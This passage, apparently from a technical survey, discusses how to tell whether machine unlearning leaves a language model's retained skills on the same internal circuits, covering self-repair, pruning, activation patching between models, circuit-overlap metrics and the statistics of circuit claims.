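If Ahmad and colleagues are right, there are no dormant components that switch on when another fails. The model is still resilient, since the logit falls by less than the disabled head's direct effect. Where the cause is erasure, the head mattered less than its direct effect suggested, because other components had been cancelling most of that effect. But erasure can't account for all of the IOI result. With the name movers disabled, GPT-2 small still favours "Mary" by a logit difference of about 3.4, and removing the cancellation can't produce that preference by itself. Other components must produce it, whether they did so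 before the knockout or increased their contribution in proportion to the loss.

### Unlearning with no training after the removal

If an unlearning update halves the output of one name mover head, backup heads compensate in the same forward pass, so the logit difference barely changes and the retain loss stays low. Later training steps then have little error to correct and do little to build a new route. Self-repair can therefore prevent some rerouting as well as resemble it. RMU leaves the weights above its target layer unchanged, so any compensation in those layers must be self-repair.

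Some unlearning methods involve no training, so any score the model retains must come from weights it already had. In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) use one such method, selective pruning. They divide each neuron's average absolute activation on the forget set by its average on the retain set, then set the neurons with the highest ratios to zero. They applied this to OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, to remove its ability to write code while trying to preserve its performance on general text. When next-token accuracy on code had fallen by about 35%, accuracy on general text had fallen by 5%, and when the drop on code reached about 80%, the drop on general text was 20%.

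Pochinkov and Schoots also pruned 0.5% of the MLP neurons and 0.5% of the attention neurons in Llama-2-7B to stop it from writing toxic comments. The share of toxic outputs fell from 1.5% to zero, and MMLU accuracy went from 33.6% to 33.0%. This is a mild test, since the model was already seldom toxic and its MMLU score was not far above guessing. Pruning further could break the model. After two such steps, MMLU accuracy dropped to zero and the text became garbled. They suspect that they had pruned a few critical neurons, for which the model evidently had no backup.

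They normally prune in small steps and recalculate the ratios after each one, partly because a backup may appear once the original neurons are gone. When they instead used the intact model's activations to choose all the neurons at once in OPT-1.3B, heavier pruning recovered some of the lost accuracy on code. Self-repair of the forgotten skill could explain this, but they did not trace the cause.

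In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) change activations while the model runs, leaving its weights unchanged. Their Neuron Adjust method records the usual range of each neuron's input on the skill to forget and on the skill to keep. If a value looks more typical of the unwanted skill, the method may mirror it around the average for the retained skill, so that an unusually high value becomes an unusually low one. They tested it on four models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. Adjusting up to 3% of the neurons weakened school mathematics with little effect on MMLU and a slight loss in Python coding. Languages were harder to separate, as making Llama-3-8B forget German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also significantly damaged at least one other language.

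For comparison, Li, Sun and Weng tried selective pruning on the same skills. They could remove mathematics and keep coding, but when they tried to remove coding and keep mathematics, the output became nonsense after they pruned just 0.01% of the neurons. Self-repair evidently did not preserve mathematics when those neurons were removed.

Self-repair is only one possible reason that some retained scores held. Both teams chose neurons that seemed to matter more to the unwanted skill, so the retained skill may hardly have used them. To find out, a researcher would have to compare the removed neurons' direct effect on the retained task with the actual loss, but neither team reports this comparison.

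Li, Sun and Weng's other method, Key Space Detection, avoids the problem. It checks whether the activations in an MLP layer fall inside a region typical of the unwanted skill and, if they do, replaces the answer with a fixed message. In Llama-3-70B it cut accuracy on school mathematics from 47.5% to 8.1% and on Python problems from 61.1% to 0.5%, while MMLU accuracy went from 64.9% to 64.8%. The original circuit runs unchanged on any question that does not trigger the fixed message, and the circuits for mathematics and coding also remain intact.

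### Separating self-repair from rerouting

Activation patching between the original and unlearned models could distinguish self-repair, which needs only the original weights, from rerouting, which needs weights that training has changed. A researcher runs the original model on prompts for the retained skill, but replaces the weakened head's output with the same head's output from the unlearned model. All later layers then recompute with their original weights.

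Suppose a name mover's direct effect was 2.0 before unlearning and is 0.5 afterwards, while a later head has gone from 0.1 to 1.3. If the later head also reaches 1.3 in the patched original, the old weights fully explain its new role. If it stays at 0.1, training has changed something. For a value in between, the increase splits into two parts:

unlearned − original = (patched − original) + (unlearned − patched)

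The first bracket is self-repair and the second is the effect of training. With a patched value of 0.9, self-repair accounts for 0.8 of the increase and training for 0.4. After pruning, the second bracket is always zero if the patch covers all the removed neurons, because the surviving neurons keep their weights.

The second bracket includes every effect of training, even a backup that has only become stronger. The reverse patch, which puts the name mover's original output back into the unlearned model, helps to interpret it. A head that was only compensating for the name mover should fall back towards 0.1, while one that has permanently taken on the role should stay near 1.3, in which case both heads write the name.

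Using the unlearned head's own output makes the result easier to trust because it tests the change that unlearning actually made, which avoids the problem that Ahmad and colleagues found with zeros and averages. The researcher should also calculate all direct effects with the original LayerNorm scale, or rescaling will look like a larger contribution from the later head.

The description of the original circuit also has to include its backups. Otherwise, a head that could already do the job before unlearning will look new afterward. Wang and colleagues' completeness check can reveal such omissions by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then comparing how much performance each loses. If the whole model loses much less, it has backups that the circuit description lacks.

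The test is harder to apply when unlearning has changed every layer, because the researcher must then decide which heads count as weakened and which as compensating. How much of the compensation is attributed to self-repair rather than training depends on that choice.

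## Comparing a circuit in two versions of a model

To distinguish self-repair from rerouting, researchers need a list of the attention heads that contribute to the task in each model. They get it by circuit discovery, which scores every connection in a model by its causal effect on one task and keeps the strongest ones. Researchers developed this method to explain single models, so to compare an original model with its unlearned version, they have to run it on both with the same prompts, scoring rule and cut-off, and then decide what counts as a difference.

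### Finding the circuit

A task for circuit discovery consists of pairs of prompts and a metric. Each pair has a clean prompt and a corrupted one, which differs in some detail and has a different answer. For the IOI task, *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) replaced the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally probable. The metric is the logit difference.

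Most skills in an unlearning evaluation don't come in such pairs. An MMLU question, for example, has no obvious corrupted partner. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) says that circuit discovery has largely been confined to a standard set of tasks because pairs are hard to build. For free-form answers, *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) proposes a run on padding tokens as the baseline, as if the model had written nothing. A comparison usually covers one narrow retained skill, and its result may not hold for the other skills in the evaluation.

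The next step is to score the connections by activation patching. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but replaces what one component sends to another with what it sends on the corrupted prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write the effect of a connection e on a metric m as

effect of e = |m(clean prompt, e set to its corrupted value) − m(clean prompt)|

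GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections between its heads and MLP layers, and testing each one directly takes a separate run. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the change in a component's output by the gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change in the receiving component's input. This estimate fails when the response is flat at the clean prompt, because a small change there has no effect even though replacing the whole activation would change the answer.

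EAP-IG (IG stands for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. For a connection from component u to component v, the score is

score(u→v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) · Σ ∂L(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂v, summed over k = 1, …, m

Here x and x′ are the vectors that encode the clean and corrupted prompts, z_u and z′_u are u's outputs on those prompts, and ∂v refers to v's input. L is the metric with its sign reversed, so a positive score means that corrupting the connection worsens the answer. The number of steps is m, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found that five were enough.

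These scores are better for ranking connections than for measuring their effects, so a list of the strongest connections is more reliable than a sum of their scores. On a task of completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that plain EAP's estimates correlated only weakly with activation patching (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as the true values. EAP-IG fixes the flat-gradient problem, but *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) still describes its estimates of effect size as poor.

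The researcher then keeps the n connections with the largest absolute scores. Absolute values matter because a circuit can include parts that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle chose the smallest n for which the circuit reached 85% faithfulness. To measure faithfulness, they ran the model on the clean prompt with every connection outside the circuit set to its corrupted value, and computed

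F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the whole model's score on clean prompts, m_∅ its score on corrupted prompts, and m_C the circuit's score. If the whole model's logit difference is 3.56 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, a circuit needs about 3.03 to reach 85%. A value below 1 suggests that the circuit lacks connections that help, while a value above 1 suggests that it lacks some that oppose the answer.

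Other researchers replace the activations outside the circuit with zeros or averages. Seth and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. A fall in faithfulness from 90% to 80% after unlearning means little unless both figures were measured with the same kind of ablation.

### Rediscovering the circuit and measuring overlap

One comparison repeats the whole procedure on the unlearned model and checks how many connections the two circuits share. The usual measure is Jaccard overlap, also called intersection over union:

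overlap = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in either circuit)

The overlap between two circuits depends heavily on their sizes. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) reports a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B, and circuits of 175 heads for the same task in two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic. If a larger circuit contained all 72 original heads, the overlap would be only 72/175, or 0.41, but recall, the share of the original circuit that reappears, would be 1. Reporting both numbers helps distinguish a circuit that gained heads from one that moved to different heads.

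*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also compares circuits by cosine and Hamming similarity, but between samples in one model, to predict which are hard to unlearn. If Hamming similarity is the share of all possible connections that two circuits either both include or both leave out, it is a poor choice here. Two circuits that each contain 1% of a model's connections and have none in common would still be 98% similar, because both leave out the other 98%.

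Overlap also needs a baseline. Two random circuits of 325 connections in GPT-2 small, 1% of the total, would share about three, for an overlap of 0.005. Even circuits for different tasks usually overlap more than this. Across ten language tasks, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle found a median overlap of 0.11 between two tasks' circuits in the same model. If a single task's circuits before and after unlearning had an overlap of 0.11, they would be no more similar than circuits for two different tasks typically are.

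Overlap can be high despite a real change, because a connection counts as shared even if its effect has halved or it now carries different information. Overlap can also be low without any change of mechanism, since circuit discovery may return different circuits for the same behaviour.

### Running the original circuit inside the unlearned model

A second comparison reuses the original model's circuit instead of searching for a new one in the unlearned model. The researcher disables every component of the unlearned model outside that circuit and measures how much of the task the remaining components still perform. This tests whether the original circuit's components can still perform the task with the unlearned model's weights.

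Prakash and colleagues tested whether a model's original circuit still worked after ordinary fine-tuning. Their task was entity tracking, where a prompt lists objects in seven boxes and the model has to name the contents of one. They replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit's original 72 with its average, then divided the circuit's accuracy by the whole model's. The old circuit recovered at least 88% of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, while random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. For the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, the overlap between old and new circuits could only be low, so overlap alone would have suggested that the models relied much less on the old circuit.

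However, a circuit can perform a task without being the one the model mainly uses. In the two-route example, the first route alone supplies 0.656 of the unlearned model's output of 0.969, a faithfulness of 68%. Accuracy could be high despite that shortfall, so the metric should be continuous, such as the logit difference.

Removing the original circuit from the unlearned model gives the complementary measurement. In the example, 32% of the output would remain, compared with nothing in the original model. In a real model, backup heads may compensate for the removal, so the researcher should also remove the circuit from the original model. Only performance beyond what remains in the original model points to a new route in the unlearned one.

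Neither measurement shows how the circuit works, so the old heads could remain fully faithful on standard prompts even if the circuit switched from the repetition rule to the last-name rule.

### Patching activations between the models

The test that separates self-repair from rerouting is a form of cross-model activation patching, which, as *Weight Patching* (2026) defines it, involves two models and one prompt instead of one model and two prompts. For a component c, the researcher computes

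effect of c = m(original model, c taken from the unlearned model) − m(original model)

Prakash and colleagues used this method to explain why the arithmetic models answered 82% of the box questions correctly, compared with 66% for Llama-7B. They looked for heads whose activations would raise Llama-7B's score and found that one group, the heads that fetch the object's name, was enough to close the gap.

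Both versions of the model score about the same on a retained skill, so swapping all the components at once would barely change the score, whatever had happened inside. Smaller swaps are more informative. In the two-route example, giving the original model only the weakened first route lowers its output from 1 to 0.656, while giving it only the new second route raises the output to 1.313. Swapping both gives 0.969. The two changes nearly cancel, so only the separate swaps show the rerouting. In a real model, self-repair would offset part of the drop from the first swap, so a small drop does not prove that the head kept its role.

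Copying activations in different directions also tests different things. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) fine-tuned three models with up to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks, then swapped KV caches between the base and fine-tuned versions. The KV cache holds the keys and values that attention uses to draw on earlier tokens. Copying the fine-tuned model's cache into the base model tests whether the cache is sufficient for the new behaviour, and copying the base model's cache into the fine-tuned model tests whether the fine-tuned model relies on its own cache.

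The fine-tuned cache was sufficient for always answering in German, and the fine-tuned model relied on it. In Llama, the cache was also sufficient for step-by-step reasoning, but the fine-tuned model kept that behaviour without it. Copying the cache into the base model would not have distinguished these two cases on its own. At one level of patching in Qwen, the fine-tuned cache was necessary but not sufficient for harmful answers, which also needed the fine-tuned weights.

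The experiment was about behaviours added by fine-tuning, but patching in both directions can also show whether a new head can contribute to a retained skill and whether the unlearned model depends on that head.

Several technical choices affect the result:

- A head's output may differ because its own weights changed or because its input did. *Weight Patching* treats swapping weights as a separate test with a different role.
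- A head ends with a matrix that writes its result into the residual stream. Patching before this matrix leaves the receiving model's output weights in use, while patching after it also brings in the source model's.
- The two models may encode the same information in different directions. A patch can then do damage even though both models use the same mechanism. Prakash and colleagues noted that their models' activations turned out to be compatible, which they could not have assumed.

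Patching random heads controls for the last problem. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches the same number of heads from outside the circuit, at the same positions, and attributes an effect to the circuit only if it is larger than the control's. It also patches from prompts that follow the same rule but contain different random tokens, to check whether the effect depends on the specific content. When patching between two models, damage from random heads would suggest a general mismatch between the models' activations rather than a change in the circuit under study.

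### Testing whether each head keeps its role

To test what a head does, a researcher changes one piece of information and predicts the answer the model should give if the head carries that information. Prakash and colleagues built such tests from two prompts and a target answer. In shortened form, the first prompt puts a document in box X, a pot in box Y and a cross in box Z, then asks about box X. The second puts a book in box A, a cup in box B and a computer in box C, then asks about box C.

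Prakash and colleagues copied the activations of selected heads from the second prompt into the run on the first. If these heads carry the position of the correct object, the model should answer "cross", the object in third place in the first prompt. If they carry the object itself, the answer should be "computer". The researchers used other pairs of prompts to test whether heads carried the label of the box. They used gradient descent to find the smallest useful set of heads for each kind of information in the original model, then repeated the tests on the same heads in the fine-tuned models.

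The same approach could detect the hypothetical change of rule in GPT-2 small. The test would copy the S-inhibition heads' output from "When Anna and Paul went to the store, Anna gave a drink to" into a run on the prompt in which John gives Mary a drink. Anna, the repeated name, comes first of the two names in her prompt. The original heads would pass on that position, so the name movers should now avoid "Mary" and favour "John". Heads that carried only the identity of the last name in the prompt would steer the name movers away from "Anna", which does not appear in the prompt about John and Mary, so the model should have little preference between those two names.

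This comparison comes closest to testing the mechanism, but it covers only the roles that researchers chose to test. One of the four groups of heads in the entity-tracking circuit responded to none of the three kinds of information, so Prakash and colleagues labeled it by its attention pattern. The tests also miss heads outside the list, so a new head may supply most of the answer even if an old one passes every test.

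### Circuit distance, circuit stability and CAD

The four comparisons so far either treat a circuit as a list or test its parts. Other measures summarize the change in connection scores as one number.

Chen and colleagues define circuit distance as the total change in causal effect over every connection in the model:

CD = Σ |I_e(before) − I_e(after)|, summed over all connections e

I_e is the absolute effect of patching connection e. They normalise the sum by the largest observed range of effects to make tasks with different logit scales comparable. They count each weight matrix inside an attention or MLP layer as a separate component, so their components are smaller than whole heads.

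The sum covers the whole model, so it includes noise and routes that did not matter before. A change of 0.001 in each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections adds up to about 32 before normalisation, far more than the logit difference on the IOI task. Because I_e is an absolute value, a connection that switches from helping the answer to opposing it equally strongly adds nothing to the distance.

Circuit stability measures how consistent the circuit is within a single model. Chen and colleagues draw two random subsets of the task's data, each containing 20% of the examples, and score all the connections on each subset. They then rank the connections by score and compute

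CS = average of ρ(scores on subset 1, scores on subset 2)

where ρ is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical. They take a high value to mean that the model has settled on a mechanism, and combine it with circuit distance as follows:

| | High stability | Low stability |
|---|---|---|
| **Small distance** | The model keeps its components and a settled mechanism | The model keeps its components but is still refining what they do |
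| **Large distance** | A settled mechanism has moved to other components | Both the components and the mechanism are being reorganised |

The readings in the bottom row need more evidence. A new mechanism can be as consistent across examples as the old one, so a large distance with high stability doesn't show that the old mechanism moved intact. When stability is low, part of the distance may come from the choice of examples. Noise also affects stability, because the ranking includes thousands of connections with almost no effect, and their order can change without affecting the task.

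Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, define circuit attribution divergence (CAD), which compares EAP-IG scores before and after unlearning but only for the original circuit:

CAD = Σ |s_e(before) − s_e(after)| / Σ |s_e(before)|, both summed over the original circuit's connections

Sadhu and colleagues designed CAD to test, on the forgotten task, whether a model's knowledge circuit has collapsed or is still there with its output redirected. They read a value near 0 as an intact circuit, a value near 1 as a dismantled one, and a value above 1 as a sign that some connections now have the opposite effect. They add measures of how far activations shift inside and outside the circuit, because a high CAD can also result from broad damage to the model.

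These readings need care on a retained task. If training makes the model more confident and doubles every score, CAD is 1 even though the circuit is intact and stronger. If the scores triple, CAD is 2 even though no score changes sign. A researcher should therefore look at the direction of the changes as well as their size. Another concern is that CAD adds up EAP-IG's effect sizes, which are inaccurate, although errors that are the same in both models would partly cancel.

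The larger problem is that CAD sums only over the original circuit's connections, so it can show that the old route has weakened but not that the model now uses a new one.

### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented scores for a model with five connections, where the original circuit is the top three:

| Connection | Before unlearning | After unlearning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
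| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.45 | +0.40 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

The original circuit is A, B and C, with a total score of 1.80. Only A changed among them, so CAD is 0.40/1.80, or 0.22. After unlearning, the three strongest connections are B, A and D. The two circuits share two of the four connections that appear in either, so their Jaccard overlap is 0.50. Over all five connections the change is 0.80 and the original total is 1.87, which gives 0.43. (This is circuit distance with a normalisation like CAD's, so that the two can be compared.)

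If D had stayed at 0.05, CAD would still be 0.22. The overlap would be 1.00, because A, B and C would remain the top three, and the change over all connections would be 0.21. CAD is therefore the same whether or not a new route replaced the lost part of A. An unchanged task score would suggest that something compensated for the loss, but it wouldn't show which connection did.

Overlap registers D but misdescribes A and C. It counts A as kept, although A lost 44% of its effect. It counts C as lost because D overtook it, although C's effect did not change. The measure over all connections includes A's loss and D's gain, but it doesn't show that D took over A's work. To establish that, the researcher would have to patch D between the models and test whether it now carries the information A used to carry.

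### What each possible answer predicts

The predictions below assume that the retained score is unchanged and that self-repair does not explain the differences. The swaps replace the activations of heads in the original model with those of the same heads in the unlearned model.

| Comparison | Same components, same mechanism | Same mechanism, different components | Different mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
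| Overlap of the rediscovered circuits | About as high as between two samples of prompts in the original model | Lower, with new heads in place of some old ones | High if the old heads took on new work, low if other heads did |
| Original circuit run in the unlearned model | About as faithful as before | Less faithful, unless the old heads can still do the task alone | Faithful on standard prompts if the same heads carry out the new mechanism |
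| Swapping heads between the models | Little effect from any swap | The old head alone lowers the score and the new head alone raises it; together they leave it about the same | On prompts where the mechanisms disagree, the answer shifts towards the new mechanism's |
| Role tests | The old heads pass | Some old heads respond more weakly, and new heads pass the same tests | Heads fail the tests that distinguish the old mechanism from the new one |
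| CAD on the retained task | Near 0 | Above 0 if the old connections weakened, with no trace of the new ones | Any value, depending on how much the old connections' effects changed |
| Change over all connections | No larger than the variation between samples of prompts | Larger, with losses in old connections and gains in new ones | Usually larger, but possibly small if the same connections carry different information |

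## How much circuits differ when the mechanism has not changed

If unlearning leaves a retained skill's mechanism unchanged, the circuits found before and after should overlap about as much as two circuits found for that skill in the original model. That overlap can be far below 1. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the circuits found by repeated searches on one copying task had an average overlap of only 0.39, although the weights were identical and only the random words in the prompts differed. An overlap of 0.39 between this model's circuit for the task and an unlearned version's circuit would therefore not be evidence of rerouting.

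### Seventy-five circuits for one copying rule

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) obtained that figure in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a study of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five words again, so the model should continue with the target. The researchers sorted words into four bands by their frequency in Pythia's pretraining text and built each prompt from a single band, with a mixed set as a control. The rule for predicting the target is the same for rare and common words.

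The circuits come from ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), which works backwards from the output. It applies activation patching to one connection at a time and drops the connection if the model's output distribution barely changes. Three searches for each model and condition, with fresh prompts for every search, gave 75 circuits.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Transfer |
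|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 81% |
| Pythia 160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 93% |
| Pythia 410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 94% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 97% |

Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band, and the gap was statistically reliable in every model. To test whether the models process rare and common words differently, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions, added those that appeared only for one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. The last column gives transfer, which is the average gain on the other conditions divided by the gain on the band itself. In Pythia 1.4B, the added connections helped nearly as much on the other conditions (73 points on average) as on their own band (76 points).

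In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Requiring a connection to appear in all five was too strict. In Pythia 1.4B, the connections that met this requirement recovered only 14%, because the search keeps different connections from a redundant group each time.

They also replaced the residual stream at the final token with the stream from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt's target at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. This is weaker evidence than the transfer test because the swap worked best in late layers (the last layer in two models), where the stream may hold little more than the answer. The result shows that the models encode the answer the same way for both bands, but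 it is less informative about how they reached it.

A transfer test is useful only if it can fail, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token determines whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, switching off the attention heads above the first layer damaged only copying, and switching off the MLP layers there damaged only answers from the table. The circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on one rule, and transfer between the rules was about −6%. The 0.21 overlap is not far below the 0.37 that Pythia 1.4B showed with a single rule, so no fixed cut-off for overlap can separate a changed mechanism from an unchanged one.

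The evidence covers one family of models and two simple tasks. One was subject-verb agreement, where transfer was between 94% and 99%. The transfer test can miss advantages smaller than one to three percentage points, and it does not account for differences in where in the prompt a connection is active.

Circuits also vary with the search method. EAP-IG, the usual method in comparisons of this kind, selected largely different connections from ACDC, with overlaps between 0.28 and 0.60. In the four larger models, EAP-IG circuits of the same size as ACDC's recovered at most 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. A study that fixes the circuit's size in advance could therefore compare two EAP-IG circuits that both fail at the task.

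### Circuits trained to be different

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for different circuits, whereas those in the previous experiment differed by accident. They trained an on-off mask over the connections of GPT-2 small, and connections outside the mask carried zeros. The training favored masks that solved the IOI task, kept few connections, and left a remainder that could not solve the task. After finding one circuit, they trained another mask with an added penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections.

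One pair of circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the model's total. Both circuits ranked the right name higher on every prompt. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined set, while two random circuits of these sizes would share about 46. When 20 searches were run without the penalty, the connections common to every circuit made up less than 1% of all those found on eight of nine tasks, and just over 1% on the ninth.

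ACDC returned different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it visited the heads of a layer, and attribution patching returned different circuits when they changed the names in the prompts. They use these results to argue against the idea that each ability has one circuit, or nearly one. They reason that if it did, repeated searches should converge on that circuit, and irrelevant choices should not affect the result.

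A theorem also suggests how different circuits could give the same prediction. Suppose each connection adds a fixed amount to the logits, so that a circuit's effect is a sum. A large model has so many possible sets of connections that some must have almost equal sums. Swapping one such set for another leaves the prediction the same if every logit shifts by less than half the margin between the best answer and the runner-up. However, this counting argument guarantees only that two sets match, and they could differ in just a handful of connections. The theorem therefore assumes that a matching pair with little overlap exists. Additivity is also at best a local approximation.

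The searches partly converged. The 20 IOI circuits had 11 connections in common despite the penalty for overlap, while 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have none. Those 11 alone gave the right answer on over 90% of prompts, and three of them alone gave it on 86.7%. Chen and colleagues argue that none of the three is indispensable, since removing any one from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%, which is puzzling because the three form a single path, so removing one already breaks it. When they barred all three connections, they still found working circuits for each order of the names separately, but not for the mixed prompts.

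The path runs from the token embeddings through the first MLP layer and one late attention head to the output. Wang and colleagues classed this head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. With all other connections at zero, the head receives no information about where to attend, so it should attend equally to every token and lower each name's logit once for each time the name occurs. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the logit for "John" falls further and the circuit favours "Mary". If this explanation is right, the isolated circuit solves the task with a rule that the intact model may never use.

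The pair of large circuits raises a similar doubt. Chen and colleagues say that such circuits are all active when the model runs normally. But when they removed the smaller circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 93% of the larger circuit remained. Either the 96 shared connections are essential, or the larger circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

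The two papers, which share one author, agree that a search returns one of many adequate circuits, but they disagree about why there are many. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that the circuits share a core, which includes the attention heads known to copy sequences. It says the model may also contain several independent pathways, but that this is unproven. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that no core is essential and that the model contains several mechanisms. It did not test whether its circuits compute the answer in the same way, so they could be variants of one mechanism or different mechanisms.

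### How faithfulness depends on the ablation

Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of ablation. Chen and colleagues mainly replaced activations with zeros, while Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used values from corrupted prompts. When Chen and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with both methods at the same threshold, the circuits averaged 2,195 connections with zeros and 353 with corrupted-prompt values.

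Circuits' scores change just as much with the values given to the connections outside the circuit. In the subject–verb task, circuits kept about 90% or more of the model's accuracy when the other connections carried values from corrupted prompts. When those connections were set to zero, the circuits' accuracy fell to between 33% and 51%. In the copying task, adding one band's own connections to the core of Pythia 410M raised accuracy by 45 points with corrupted-prompt values and by 36 points with averages. With zeros, which had broken the model, it raised accuracy by only 0.1 points.

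Whether a difference appears at all can even depend on the values used in the ablation. With corrupted-prompt values, the band-specific connections had a small but statistically significant advantage, helping their own band more than the others. That advantage disappeared with zeros, and Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the ablation. But the larger models failed almost completely with zeros, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. With averages, the advantage in the three largest models grew to between five and seven points, but varied too much to be statistically significant. A small difference between bands therefore remains possible.

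Circuit tests also differ in whether they keep only the selected connections or every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit. For Pythia 1.4B, keeping every outgoing connection raised the accuracy of the circuit formed by the connections common to all five conditions by 85 percentage points. Prakash and colleagues kept whole heads when they tested the old circuit in a fine-tuned model. The same test after unlearning would also keep any new connections between the old heads, so a rerouted skill could look as if it still ran on its original circuit.

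### How many tests a claim about circuits needs

Some of this uncertainty comes from testing too few prompts. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed that source of error by computing every result on a fixed set of 2,048 prompt pairs. The two prompts in each pair differ only in which name is repeated, so their right answers differ. The researchers took the outputs of a set of heads at the last token of one prompt and inserted them into a run on the other. They counted a success if the model then preferred the first prompt's answer.

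They did this for all 16,384 subsets of the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small, and repeated the procedure in five models of the same architecture that differ from one another only in their random seed. All six preferred the right name on at least 98.9% of prompts. (GPT-2 small scored 99.6%, which supports Wang and colleagues' figure over the much lower one from Xu.)

GPT-2 small needed three heads to exceed a 90% success rate, as its best pair reached only 46.6%. All three are among the four S-inhibition heads listed by Wang and colleagues, so different methods identified the same heads, which is reassuring. In each of the other five models, two heads were enough. At a 95% threshold, however, two of those five needed a third head, because their best pairs succeeded just over 90% of the time. One model's count went from two to three and back to two during the second half of its pretraining,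 while its accuracy stayed at 97% or higher.

These results concern components rather than mechanisms, despite the title. Two or three heads can carry out the same computation, and in all five models the first head of the pair was in the same layer and the second was one or two layers later. The counts do show that changing the seed alone can change a circuit's size, and that a small shift near the threshold can look like a structural change.

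He and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of tests that a claim needs. A certificate is a rule for deciding when to assert a claim, with a probability of at most α of asserting it falsely. Any certificate that is sure to assert a true claim eventually needs, on average,

number of tests ≥ log(1/α) / D*

D* measures how much information each test gives, on average, for telling the actual mechanism apart from the closest one that would make the claim false. Take the claim that some set of at most k heads succeeds more often than a threshold τ. If the best such set succeeds at rate μ, then

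D* = μ · log(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) · log((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

With α = 0.05 and τ = 0.9, a set that succeeds 97.5% of the time needs at least 69 tests, and one that succeeds 90.5% of the time needs about 21,000. When the success rate is close to τ, halving the gap between them roughly quadruples the number of tests needed. The paper's own certificate took a median of 391 tests for the model at 97.5% and 93,916 for GPT-2 small at 90.5%.

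If D* is zero, no number of tests is enough. He and colleagues built two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that give identical outputs for every input at the time of measurement. Testing those outputs can never tell the networks apart, but recording one internal unit did so at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

The usual practice is to estimate each candidate circuit's success on a batch of prompts and compare the best estimate with the threshold. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this method still asserted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Choosing the best of many candidates favours those that scored well on the batch by chance.

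The number of tests needed also depends on the form of the claim. One successful pair of heads is enough to show that some pair carries the answer, but showing that no pair does requires ruling out every pair. In seven instruction-tuned models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues certified 220 of 223 claims of the first kind, using between 32 and about 45,000 tests for each. Ruling out all pairs in a model took 100,000 to 300,000 tests. After unlearning, it should therefore take far fewer tests to certify that the old heads can still carry the answer than to certify that no new set of heads can.

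### Controls for a study of unlearning

Comparing one circuit from before unlearning with one from after doesn't show which of several possible causes made them differ. Each control below isolates one cause. The overlap values are made up for illustration.

| Circuits compared | Overlap | What could make them differ |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, two samples of prompts | 0.45 | The search |
| Original model and a copy trained on retain data alone | 0.41 | The search and further training |
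| Original and unlearned model | 0.30 | The search, further training and the forget loss |
| Two unlearned copies with different seeds | 0.33 | The search and chance differences between the runs |

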